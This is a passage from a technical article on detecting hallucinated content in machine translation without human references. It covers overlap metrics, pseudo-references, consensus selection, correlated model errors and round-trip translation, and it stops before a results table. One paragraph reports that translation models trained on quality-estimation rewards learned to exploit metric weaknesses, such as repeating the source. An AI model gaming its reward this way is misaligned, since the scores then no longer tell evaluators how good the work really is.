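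BLEU's correlation with human judgements of single sentences was only 0.08 to 0.11, whichever of the four references it used. COMET-QE, which uses no reference, reached 0.17. Averaging the scores over several references improved the results, but using more than seven brought little further improvement.

### Why a false sentence can score higher than a faithful one

Suppose the comparison text is "The meeting was postponed until Friday". The simplest overlap score is F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The faithful paraphrase "They put the meeting off to Friday" shares three words with the comparison text ("the", "meeting" and "Friday"). The two sentences have 6 and 7 words, so F1 is 6/13, or 0.46. The false sentence "The meeting was postponed until Monday" shares five words, so its F1 is 10/12, or 0.83.

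BLEU and chrF give the same ranking:

| Output | F1 | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| They put the meeting off to Friday | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| The meeting was postponed until Monday | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| The important meeting was postponed until Friday | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Under the annotators' rule, "Monday" is only a mistranslation. "Important" in the last row is a true hallucination, and it lowers F1 even less. BLEU is zero for the paraphrase because the two sentences share no three-word sequence.

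These measures give every word the same weight, whether or not the meaning depends on it. The paraphrase scores lower than the false sentence because it loses points for each harmless change, and the false sentence loses them only for the wrong day. Any threshold that rejected the false sentence would also reject the faithful one. The problem is worse in longer sentences, because one wrong word out of thirty hardly affects the score.

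*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) tested many measures on pairs of this kind. Each of its 36,476 examples has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and a worse one. A measure passes if it gives the good translation the higher score. In one example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album". The bad translation is the same except that "Garza" replaces "Madonna". The good one is "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though". The bad translation has an F1 score of 0.91, and the good one has 0.55.

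Amrhein and colleagues count wrong names, dates and numbers as hallucinations, so their category is broader than the annotators'. On these examples, BLEU passed about 29 per cent of the time and chrF about 43 per cent, while CometKiwi, which used no reference, passed about 75 per cent. (They report passes minus failures as a share of the total, which gives −0.42, −0.14 and 0.49.) Ties count as failures, which probably hurt BLEU, because if the reference has "November", neither the correct "Nov." nor the false "August" matches it as a word.

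F1 can also miss errors that change only the word order. One reference in the collection places a speaker in Oslo in 1932 and in Zurich in 1936, and the bad translation swaps the two cities. It contains exactly the same words as the reference, so its F1 is a perfect 1.

Trained measures that use a reference partly share this weakness. In another set of examples, one machine translation said a feathered dinosaur had "crumbs" instead of claws. Amrhein and colleagues corrected such errors once with the reference's own word ("claws") and once with a synonym ("talons"). With the synonym, the average score of the trained measures that use a reference fell by 0.22, while the scores of reference-free measures hardly changed. Replacing BLEU with a trained measure therefore doesn't completely solve the problem if the evaluator still compares the output with a single pseudo-reference.

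### Paraphrase and hallucination in sign language translation

Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) tested how overlap measures and language-model judges respond to rewording and to hallucination in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*. They had human references throughout, so they did not test reference-free evaluation, but their findings about overlap are useful here.

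They used four systems that turn videos of weather forecasts in German Sign Language into German text. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the systems' outputs, and Yazdani and colleagues scored both versions against the references. Besides BLEU and chrF, they used ROUGE, another overlap measure, and BLEURT, a model trained to compare an output's meaning with the reference's. They also used GEMBA, a prompt that asks a language model for a score from 0 to 100. The GEMBA figures below are averages over four language models. Each cell gives the score before and after paraphrasing:

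| Measure | Signformer | SEM-SLT | SpaMo | TwoStream-SLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 14.8 → 5.7 | 23.7 → 10.0 | 22.2 → 9.3 | 28.2 → 12.7 |
| chrF | 35.0 → 31.7 | 45.8 → 38.3 | 44.2 → 38.6 | 50.5 → 43.3 |
| ROUGE | 32.8 → 27.7 | 47.9 → 38.0 | 43.2 → 35.3 | 50.3 → 40.5 |
| BLEURT | 0.425 → 0.452 | 0.484 → 0.537 | 0.542 → 0.558 | 0.597 → 0.604 |
| GEMBA | 58.8 → 60.1 | 62.9 → 68.0 | 69.9 → 71.6 | 75.5 → 76.8 |

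After paraphrasing, BLEU fell by more than half for every system, and the best system scored lower than the worst one had before. No human checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning, so some of the drop may reflect real errors. But BLEURT rose in every case, which suggests that most of the drop came from the change in wording.

The higher GEMBA scores are also suspicious because GPT-4o-mini saw only the systems' German text. It could make a clumsy sentence clearer but could not recover anything a system had missed in the video. Yazdani and colleagues suspect that language models prefer text written by language models.

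The hallucination test used real outputs rather than inserted errors. Llama-3-70B compared each output with its reference and graded the severity of any hallucination, from none to full, on much the same scale as Dale and colleagues used. The number of full hallucinations among the 642 test sentences ranged from 24 for TwoStream-SLT to 177 for Signformer.

All five measures fell as severity rose. BLEU fell most sharply, and chrF and ROUGE more gradually. Yazdani and colleagues suspect that BLEURT and GEMBA score fluent text with small hallucinations too highly. These results are weaker evidence than the paraphrase test because the grader and the measures compared outputs with the same references. The grader could have mistaken an unusual but correct wording for a hallucination, and BLEU would also have given that wording a low score.

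One example shows how better style can hide an invention. The reference forecasts that the weather will slowly calm down over the weekend, while the system's output forecasts calm and fairly dry winter weather. GEMBA gave this output 65, then 85 after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it, although the paraphrase kept the dry winter weather. In most such cases, however, paraphrasing left the score unchanged or lowered it, and no full hallucination scored above 50.

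### What overlap does catch

Overlap measures detect an addition well when nothing else has changed. Amrhein and colleagues tested metrics on pairs of translations that were identical except for one extra phrase. BLEU detected the addition about 87 per cent of the time and chrF 82 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for CometKiwi and 23 per cent for COMET-QE. *ACES* (2023) repeated the test a year later and found nearly the same results for BLEU and chrF. Two independent translators would rarely produce sentences that match so closely, so an evaluator using a pseudo-reference should expect much lower accuracy from these measures.

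Overlap can also reveal untranslated text. Some reference-free measures almost always scored an exact copy of the source higher than a real translation, because the copy has the same vector as the source. An evaluator can detect copying by calculating chrF between the output and the source. A score close to 1 means the system copied the sentence instead of translating it, except in the rare case of a source that needs no translation, such as a list of names.

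Overlap with a comparison text in the right language also helps detect output in a similar but wrong language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. chrF passed about 85 per cent of tests of this kind, and CometKiwi passed 32 per cent.

Measuring repetition doesn't require a comparison text in the same language. The top n-gram count is the number of times the most frequent four-word phrase occurs in a text. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins flagged a translation if its count was at least two higher than the source's and its quality score was among the lowest 1 per cent. This detector made no false alarms but missed most of the repetitive hallucinations. The rule is so strict that it misses their own example about aporia. The phrase "is the name of" occurs twice in the translation, and no four-word phrase occurs more than once in the source, so the difference is one.

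The score seldom falls to zero even for wholly unrelated output, which should be the easiest case to detect because it shares little with any correct translation. The invented sentence about friendly hotel staff has an F1 of 0.17 against its reference, only because both contain "the" and "and". Earlier researchers treated a chrF below 1 per cent as a sign of hallucination. When Guerreiro, Voita and Martins applied that threshold to their 1.3 million translations, it flagged only two. As with embeddings, the scores of mismatched sentences would give a better threshold.

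## What does agreement between independent translators show?

A pseudo-reference can be wrong, so matching it does not prove that an output is faithful. A match is still evidence, because faithful translations of a sentence all say roughly the same thing, while a translator who ignores the sentence could write almost anything. Two translators working separately are therefore unlikely to agree unless both used the source. The two invented versions of the Santali article, for example, had nothing in common. If another model had written about the same railway line as GPT-5, the most likely explanation would be that both had understood the article.

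Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Reference Language based Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, used the same idea to train a system for English and Romanian. They had no sentence pairs in those two languages, but they did have English sentences with French translations. An English sentence and its French counterpart should have the same Romanian translation, so they measured quality by how well the two Romanian outputs agreed. They thought it was impossible to judge quality from the source and output alone. An evaluator could use this method for any document that exists in two languages, by translating both versions into a third and comparing the results.

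### From pseudo-references to consensus

The term "pseudo-reference" goes back to Albrecht and Hwa's *Regression for Sentence-Level MT Evaluation with Pseudo References* (2007), which explains the idea with points on a line. If a perfect translation sits at one end of the line, an output's distance from it fixes the output's position. An imperfect translation sits somewhere in the middle, so the output could lie on either side of it, and a second imperfect translation is needed to fix the position. Several imperfect translations might therefore locate an output about as well as one good human translation.

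Imperfect translations are hard to use for comparison because nobody knows how far each one is from a correct translation. Albrecht and Hwa addressed this by training a model on outputs that people had already scored. If a system's translations often resemble outputs with low human scores, the model learns to treat similarity to that system as a bad sign. The model also used each output's fluency.

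They tested this on 447 Chinese sentences that four people and ten machine translation systems had put into English. Four of the systems supplied the pseudo-references, and the other six supplied the outputs to score. The table gives the correlation with human judgements of single sentences:

| Comparison texts | BLEU | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Four human translations | 0.628 | 0.644 |
| Four machine translations | 0.614 | 0.632 |
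| One human translation | 0.536 | 0.597 |
| One machine translation, from the best of the four systems | 0.576 | 0.596 |
| One machine translation, from the worst of the four systems | 0.371 | 0.495 |

As references, four machine translations did nearly as well as four human ones and better than a single human one. But a poor machine translation helped little. Fluency alone gave a correlation of 0.459, and adding the worst system's translations as references raised it by only a few hundredths.

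The trained model was also much worse at judging bad output, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use such a model to find hallucinations. With four pseudo-references, its correlation was 0.498 on sentences from the best system and 0.243 on sentences from the worst. Albrecht and Hwa point out that there are far more ways to translate badly than well, so the training examples cover bad translations less thoroughly.

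A year later, Albrecht and Hwa (2008), in *The Role of Pseudo References in MT Evaluation*, repeated the experiment on translations from German, Spanish and French. On five of six test sets, BLEU agreed with human judges better with three pseudo-references than with one human reference. They suggest that an output and a pseudo-reference rarely share a wrong word, because good systems get most words right. They had also picked three systems with relatively different approaches to translation. Much of the recent evidence concerns systems that are more alike.

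Consensus selection extends the idea to a whole set of translations. Each candidate is scored against all the others as if they were references, and the one with the highest average wins:

$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c\in C}\;\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c'\in C,\;c'\neq c}u(c,c')$$

Here *C* is the set of candidates and *u* is any measure of similarity between two translations, such as COMET. Researchers call this method minimum Bayes risk decoding. Suppose three faithful candidates have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and a fourth, with invented content, has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. Each faithful candidate averages (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6 and the invented one averages 0.2, so the method selects a faithful candidate. If three candidates share the same invention and only one is faithful, the averages are reversed and the method selects a candidate with the invention. *Trained MT Metrics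 Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) notes that consensus selection has been shown to depend on a robust similarity measure.

### What a match or a mismatch is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an output is invented (*I*) rather than faithful (*F*), given that a second translation agrees with it (*A*):

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(F)\,P(A\mid F)}$$

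Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of outputs are invented. Suppose also that the second translator agrees with a faithful output 80 per cent of the time, since even good translators sometimes read a sentence differently, and matches an invented output by coincidence 1 per cent of the time. If the two translations agree, the chance that the output is invented is 0.0005/(0.0005 + 0.76), or about 0.07 per cent.

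That assumes nobody else makes up the same thing. Now let 30 per cent of inventions be shared, so that both translators produce the same false content and agree as often as two faithful translators would. For 10,000 outputs, the two cases look like this:

| Case | Result | Faithful outputs | Invented outputs | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared inventions | Agreement | 7,600 | 5 | 0.07% |
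| No shared inventions | Disagreement | 1,900 | 495 | 21% |
| 30% of inventions shared | Agreement | 7,600 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 30% of inventions shared | Disagreement | 1,900 | 376 | 17% |

If independent translators never invent the same content, their agreement is excellent evidence of faithfulness. Disagreement is weak evidence of invention, since it raises the probability only from 5 to 21 per cent. A detector that flagged every disagreement would therefore have a precision of 21 per cent, although its recall would be 99 per cent.

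Shared inventions mainly weaken agreement as evidence of faithfulness. The chance that an agreed output is invented rises about 24-fold, and a quarter of all inventions now pass the test. Adding translators doesn't solve the problem if they all share the same 30 per cent. If a third translator must also agree, about 96 inventions and 6,080 faithful outputs would pass, so 1.6 per cent of agreed outputs would still be invented.

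Shared inventions weaken the evidence from agreement far more where invention is common. If half of all outputs were invented, as may happen in a language with very little training text, an output on which translators agreed would have a 1.2 per cent chance of being invented if they shared no inventions, and a 24 per cent chance if they shared 30 per cent of them. Agreement is therefore least reliable in the languages where evaluators have the fewest other methods.

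The calculation treats each output as either faithful or invented, so to catch small additions, the evaluator has to apply it to each claim separately. Two Italian translations of a hotel description can agree that the room has a sea view even if only one calls the view breathtaking. An evaluator who scored the whole sentence would count that as agreement and miss the addition.

The translations also have to agree in meaning rather than wording, so an inference model or an embedding compares them better than an overlap measure does. This comparison is easier than one between source and output because both translations are in the same language.

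### Why translators make the same mistakes

Two models may produce the same hallucination because they were trained on the same text. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues found that several multilingual translation models produced the same toxic hallucinations for many different source sentences. When they searched the web data behind the training set, they found translations that matched these hallucinations exactly.

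A model can also learn hallucinations from another model. One of the systems in that study, SMaLL100, was trained to imitate a larger model from the M2M family, and some of its toxic hallucinations were copies of the larger model's. When Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues used one M2M model as a backup for another, it corrected detached hallucinations less often than repetitive ones, which they attribute to the models' shared training data. The largest M2M model was particularly poor at correcting SMaLL100's detached hallucinations, and they take this as a sign that a model's defects can carry over to a model trained to imitate it. Systems from outside the family improved the translations more.

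A cue in the source may be enough to lead two language models to the same hallucination. A second model that recognised only the word "Panama" in the Kanuri sentence might well write about the Panama Papers, as Gemini did, since both were trained on much the same English text about Panama. For the same reason, two models might independently add "breathtaking" to a view of the sea.

Little direct evidence exists on how often translators share inventions, but researchers have measured shared errors on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the rate was 42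 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected from random guessing.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A difference in company is therefore weak evidence that two models' errors are independent.

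*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in newer models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the models was right. So on many questions only a minority of models had the correct answer, and counting votes could not identify it.

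These rates do not carry over directly to translation. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, often including an especially plausible one, whereas an invented translation can contain anything. Two models would therefore probably make the same error less often when translating. But in the calculation above, even a 30 per cent rate of shared errors removes most of the value of agreement as evidence, and that rate is well below those on these tests.

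Developers of translation models also tend to start from the same few base models. *Tower+* (2025) compares Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as starting points and finds that a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters translates better than a Qwen model with 14 billion. Other developers who run this comparison will presumably reach the same conclusion. Google built TranslateGemma on the next version, Gemma 3.

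TranslateGemma depends on other systems in further ways. According to *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate each source text in a set 128 times and used MetricX, a QE model, to pick the best versions as training material. It then trained TranslateGemma further, partly by rewarding translations that scored well on MetricX. If an evaluator compares TranslateGemma with Gemini and uses MetricX to choose between them, none of the three is independent of the others.

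There is some evidence that an evaluating model need not be biased by its closeness to the systems it rates. In *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021) used one translation model to rate other systems by the probability it gave to their outputs. They measured how close the model was to each system and found no sign that this biased the ratings. The model also did not have to be the best translator, since its own translations were average or worse for most language pairs. But the study ranked whole systems on test sets of about 1,600 sentences. A hallucination detector has to find individual inventions, and a few that two systems shared would hardly change either system's average score.

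### A test on 3,277 documents

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with pseudo-references. The Conference on Machine Translation compares translation systems every year, and in 2026 ten of its language pairs had no human references. Kanojia and colleagues built pseudo-references for those pairs and six others, covering 3,277 documents in total. Most were speech transcripts, and the rest included social media posts, news articles and text from software.

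Seven models translated the documents: two general-purpose commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and five open-weight models, including TranslateGemma and a version of Tower+. Most were run with several prompts. The simplest prompt gave only the organisers' instructions. Others asked the model to analyse the source first, showed it sample translations, or described the video or screenshot that went with the text. The 26 combinations of model and prompt produced about 80,000 candidate translations.

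Three QE models (MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET) scored every candidate. The first selection method ranked the candidates for each document by MetricX and by CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank. The second method, based on consensus, took the top three candidates from the first, scored each with COMET against the other two, and kept the one with the highest average score.

Kanojia and colleagues then ran a language identification program over the selected documents and compared the result with the language each should have been in:

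| Target language | Documents | Wrong language, QE selection | Wrong language, consensus | Wrong language, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | 29 | 0 |
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Indonesian | 198 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| All others | 2,485 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 3,277 | 154 | 87 | 0 |

The Indonesian cases are false alarms, because the program mistook correct Indonesian for Malay. That leaves 145 real errors for QE selection and 74 for consensus. Nearly all the wrong Kazakh and Armenian documents were in Russian, and most of the wrong Belarusian ones were in Ukrainian. The intended languages all have a neighbour with far more training text. The two languages need not be related, as Kazakh is a Turkic language, and Armenian even has its own alphabet.

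For one transcript of film dialogue, the prompt explicitly asked for Kazakh, but the top candidate was in fluent Russian. It scored higher than the best Kazakh candidate on all three QE models, so no weighting of their scores could have rejected it.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness while training translation models. For an English sentence about gymnastics that was meant to be translated into Chinese, both xCOMET and MetricX scored a Korean translation as better than a Chinese one, although the Chinese one was repetitive. Training with QE scores as rewards made such weaknesses worse, and a model could end up just repeating the source sentence. Translators can therefore also become dependent if several developers reward their models with the same QE scores, because the models can learn to exploit the same weaknesses.

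### Why consensus failed and a simple check worked

Consensus roughly halved the errors but could not remove them. It chose only among the three candidates the QE models already preferred, so no Kazakh version could win if all three were in Russian. If two were in Russian, each counted as support for the other. Kanojia and colleagues note that consensus scoring may treat agreement between candidates in the same wrong language as evidence in their favour.

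The 26 combinations were also far from independent, because a model can repeat the same mistake across prompts. EuroLLM, for example, wrote 50 documents in the wrong script with the simplest prompt, but 442 to 453 with each of the three prompts that asked for an analysis first. Counting each combination as a separate translator would give EuroLLM several votes for the same mistake.

Part of the problem is that COMET measures similarity of meaning, and a Russian version of the dialogue may be perfectly faithful to the English. The experiment is therefore good evidence that translators share errors and that consensus favors those errors, but not that consensus selected invented content. Kanojia and colleagues do cite earlier work in which consensus selection with COMET, given enough candidates, chose untranslated copies of the source and translations with wrong numbers.

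Their solution was to check the language separately. The new method standardises each candidate's MetricX score against the other candidates for the same document to get a score *F*, with higher values for better candidates. It then subtracts a penalty if the program identifies the wrong language:

$$F(c)\leftarrow F(c)-\lambda\,p(c),\qquad \lambda=3$$

Here *p(c)* is the program's confidence in its identification. In the film dialogue, the Russian candidate scored 0.82 and the best Kazakh one scored 0.71. The program identified the Russian with complete confidence, so the penalty was 3, which lowered that candidate's score to −2.18 and left the Kazakh version with the highest score.

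Without the penalty, the new method chose 162 documents in the wrong language. With λ = 0.5 it chose 18, and with λ = 3 it chose none. The average MetricX score hardly changed, because the Russian versions had scored only slightly better than the correct ones.

The zero calls for caution because the same program set the penalty and counted the errors. It would miss any document whose language it misidentified in both steps, and it penalised some correct Indonesian. Still, a lightweight language identifier solved a problem that three QE models and a consensus method had not. Liu and colleagues did something similar in training, giving any translation in the wrong language the lowest possible score.

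Kanojia and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to correct the selected translations. With a strict prompt, this left 19 documents flagged, 18 of them Indonesian. But GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98 per cent of the documents, although fewer than 5 per cent had the error it was meant to correct.

### How good were the pseudo-references?

The conference later published human scores for the competing systems, so Kanojia and colleagues could compare the judges' ranking with the one they got by scoring each system by chrF against their pseudo-references. A person had also translated 1,363 of the passages from scratch. On these passages, the correlation with the judges' ranking of 30 systems was 0.83 using the pseudo-references and 0.82 using the human translations.

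Kendall's tau measures agreement between the two rankings, based on how many pairs of systems they put in the same order. A value of 0.83 means that they agree on more than nine in ten pairs. By this test, the pseudo-references were as useful as human ones. But the test covered only one overlap measure and the six language pairs that had human translations, none of which included Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

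The judges also scored the pseudo-references themselves, from 0 to 100, as if they came from another competing system. Those selected from GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within about two points of the six strongest systems, while those selected from the open models scored 14 to 17 points below all six. Gemini's own entry in the competition scored almost the same on both groups of source documents, so the documents don't explain the gap. The selection method had picked bad translations when better ones were available.

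The scores for each model suggest why:

| Model | Average MetricX error, all its candidates | Human score, its selected translations |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower+ | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya Expanse | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

TranslateGemma had the best MetricX score of the seven, but human judges gave its selected translations the second-lowest score. Google had trained TranslateGemma to do well on MetricX, so a good MetricX score for it is much weaker evidence of quality than the same score for a model without such training. The training did bring real improvements, since human raters in Google's own test preferred TranslateGemma to Gemma 3 for seven of ten language pairs. But it can't fully explain the mismatch between MetricX and the human judges unless something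 similar happened with HY-MT1.5, a translation model that MetricX overrated almost as badly.

Texts with such faults could still rank systems well because ranking averages over many passages, and a bad reference for one passage tends to lower every system's score on it. A hallucination detector judges one output at a time, so these effects don't help it. When Kanojia and colleagues tested their three QE models on the previous year's human scores, the models picked the better of two translations only 56 to 58 per cent of the time. The judges in 2026 marked errors as minor or major but did not record their type, so we can't tell how many of the faults in the pseudo-references were inventions.

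The ranking's one conspicuous error was GPT-5.5, which scored highest against the pseudo-references but came eighth with human judges. It had written 23 per cent of the pseudo-references itself, and chrF gives higher scores to translations that share wording with the reference. Albrecht and Hwa faced the same problem in 2008, when Systran was both a source of pseudo-references and one of the systems under test. They expected their trained model to limit the bias, because it had learned how much weight to give Systran's translations and could also compare the output with that of two other systems. Kanojia and colleagues instead published the origin of every pseudo-reference, so anyone scoring GPT-5.5 can first remove the ones it wrote.

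## Does translating the output back expose invented content?

The forward leg of a round trip translates the source text, and the return leg translates the output back into the source language. An overlap measure, an embedding, a language model or a person who knows only the source language can then compare the result with the original. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, credit Richard Brislin with establishing the method in a 1970 article on back-translation for cross-cultural research.

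The method is most useful to people who translate out of their own language. An aid worker who has an English leaflet translated into Kanuri can read the English that comes back. Someone with an English version of the Santali article gains less, because translating it back produces Santali, which they can't read. A program could compare the two Santali texts, but embeddings for such languages are often poor. The recent tests described below all start from English.

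### Why lost content should stay lost

The back-translator sees only the output, so it can't restore anything the forward leg lost, except by guessing. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. Let *X* be the source, *Y* the output and *Z* the back-translation. If *Z* depends on the source only through the output, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one text reduces uncertainty about another. The back-translation cannot contain more information about the source than the output does. To see why, write the information that *Y* and *Z* together give about *X* in two ways:

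$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because *Z* adds no information about the source for someone who already has *Y*. The last term on the right can't be negative, so *I*(*X*;*Z*) is at most *I*(*X*;*Y*).

Suppose a system is asked to translate an English sentence about compulsory face masks in Panama into Kanuri, but writes about the Panama Papers instead. The Kanuri would not mention masks, so translating it back into English would almost certainly produce a sentence about the Panama Papers too. The aid worker would see immediately that something had gone wrong.

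The inequality doesn't guarantee that a round trip will expose small additions, because it limits only how much of the source the back-translation can recover. If an Italian hotel description contains everything in the source and also calls the sea view breathtaking, no source information is missing. The addition will show up only if the back-translator keeps the word, as a careful one usually would, and the evaluator notices it. The argument for round trips is therefore much stronger for detached output than for the small additions that language models make in well-resourced languages.

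The inequality also describes an average over many texts, so it doesn't rule out a correct guess on any one of them. Suppose a source names one of four equally likely cities and the translation leaves the name out. A back-translator that adds one of the four will be right a quarter of the time. But if nine out of ten such texts name Paris, a back-translator that always adds "Paris" will be right 90 per cent of the time, even though its answer contains no information about the particular source.

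Finally, the back-translator must not have seen the source. A language model that translates in both directions within one conversation can repeat the original, and one that has memorised a well-known text may be able to restore it from a fragment.

### When the round trip misleads

*Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives an example from Babelfish, a free online translator of the time. Babelfish translated the English idiom "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless. The first word is the name of a bird and the last is still English. Babelfish then translated the phrase back into English as "tit for tat", exactly matching the original.

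A system that copied the whole source without translating it would get a perfect round-trip score, so the evaluator should first check that the output is in the right language.

Translating back can also hide an error by reversing it. Suppose Gemini, which confused "fever" with "frog" when translating from Nigerian Fulfulde, also confused them when translating into it. An English warning about fever would become a Fulfulde warning about frogs, then be translated back into English as a warning about fever.

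The back-translator may also restore content that the forward translation dropped. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives an example in which "Kim Jong Un" becomes "Kim" in the forward translation and "Kim Jong Un" again in the back-translation. The full name is easy to predict in a news story, so the round trip hides the omission.

A poor round-trip result is also ambiguous, because the error may have occurred in the translation back. Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian that Somers considered quite acceptable, but translated it back into English as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

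A round trip can change a sentence even when neither translation is at fault. *SemMT* (2020), which uses round trips to test translation software, points out that Chinese and Japanese nouns are the same in the singular and the plural. A faithful Japanese translation of "the cats" may therefore return as "the cat".

### Somers's experiments

Somers tested whether such cases would average out over longer texts by putting four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online systems. He scored the forward translations against references and the back-translations against the sources. The two sets of BLEU scores had a correlation of −0.04. The correlation was 0.61 with the F-score, another overlap measure, but he still thought this far too low to be useful. For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation ranked fourth or fifth on the round trip.

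The round trip often scored higher than the forward translation, and the difference was greatest when the forward translation was poor. When these systems could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word for word, and translating it back restored most of the original words. One sentence about an acquittal in a Russian court became garbled German and then garbled English. The final English still contained about two thirds of the original words and had a BLEU score of 0.59.

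In a second experiment, Somers compared three texts that had proved hard to translate with three that he expected to be easy: *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, Canadian weather forecasts and phrases for tourists. The forward translations of the easy texts scored higher, but the round trips made all six texts look about equally difficult. A year later, van Zaanen and Zwarts tested the method with several translation systems and also rejected it, in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*.

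Somers thought his result might be due to the scoring rather than to round-trip translation, because both of his measures reward matching words whether or not the sentence makes sense. He wanted to repeat the experiments with human ratings.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

Moon and colleagues at Papago, a Korean translation service, examined this doubt in 2020. They cite an earlier study in which human scores for round trips did correlate with human scores for the forward translations. They then replaced BLEU with two measures of meaning. SBERT compares whole-sentence embeddings, and BERTScore matches two sentences token by token.

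One English sentence, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", was translated into German and came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". BLEU ranked this round trip 1,947th out of 1,997, although the meaning is intact. SBERT ranked it 1,001st.

They also tested how much the back-translator matters. They took the output of 22 English–German systems, had eight different back-translators return it to English, and compared the scores with human judgements of the 22 systems. The table shows the correlations for four of the eight. The second column gives the back-translator's own quality on a German–English test:

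| Back-translator | Its own BLEU | Round trip scored with BLEU | With SBERT | With BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 47.0 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Microsoft | 42.7 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Facebook | 42.2 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Weakest model tested | 31.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

SBERT gave high correlations even with a poor back-translator, so much of the trouble Somers found probably came from counting words. But German was a favourable case. For systems that translated English into Chinese, the correlation was only 0.26 with SBERT and 0.07 with BERTScore. All these correlations are for whole systems, with each system's scores averaged over many sentences.

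Skorobogat and colleagues add that neural systems no longer copy in the way that misled Somers. That is true of ordinary output, but Liu and colleagues found that training a model on QE scores can lead it to repeat the source.

### One model for both legs, or two?

The simplest approach is to have one model translate the text and then translate it back. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) do this in *M-GATE*, using separate requests so that the model cannot see the source when it translates back. They concede that meaning may survive the round trip by luck or because errors in the two translations cancel out. They also can't tell which translation caused a failure, or whether the model failed to understand the text or to express it in the other language.

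An independent back-translator is less likely to undo errors peculiar to the forward model. Using the same back-translator for every system, as Moon and colleagues did, also means that differences in the scores must come from the forward translations. But the back-translator is only partly independent, because models from different companies share many errors.

The best translation system is not necessarily the best one for translating back. In the table above, Google's system had the highest BLEU score, but Microsoft's gave slightly higher correlations on all three measures. Moon and colleagues suspect that some back-translators make good and bad systems harder to tell apart by turning faulty output into text too close to the original, as in the Kim Jong Un example.

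A second back-translator mainly reduces false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 outputs are invented, and that a back-translator exposes 90 per cent of the inventions but garbles 10 per cent of the faithful outputs. The evaluator would flag 45 inventions and 95 faithful outputs, a precision of 0.32. If the evaluator flagged only outputs that a second back-translator with the same error rates also rendered differently from the source, about 41 inventions and 9 or 10 faithful outputs would remain. Precision would rise to 0.81, while recall would fall from 0.90 to 0.81. The real gain would be smaller, because some faithful outputs are hard for any back-translator, such as a Japanese sentence that leaves the number of cats open.

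### Eight chains of four languages

Skorobogat and colleagues revived the method in April 2026 to compare language models. They selected 200 English texts, of which a fifth were academic abstracts and a fifth were informal writing with slang and idioms. The rest tested things such as implied meaning, politeness and references across sentences.

Each model translated every text through a chain of four languages and then back into English. One chain used Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and another used Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The eight chains produced 1,600 samples per model. The instructions in the prompt were to use natural wording and not to add or omit anything.

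A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compared the final English text with the original and listed the errors, including additions. Each minor error took 1 point off the score, each major error 5, and each critical error, which included any hallucination, 25. A text needed at least 80 points to pass, so if the deductions start from 100, a single hallucination is enough to fail it. Model judges have weaknesses, but this one only had to compare English with English.

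The table gives the percentage of texts that passed for five of the 22 model versions tested:

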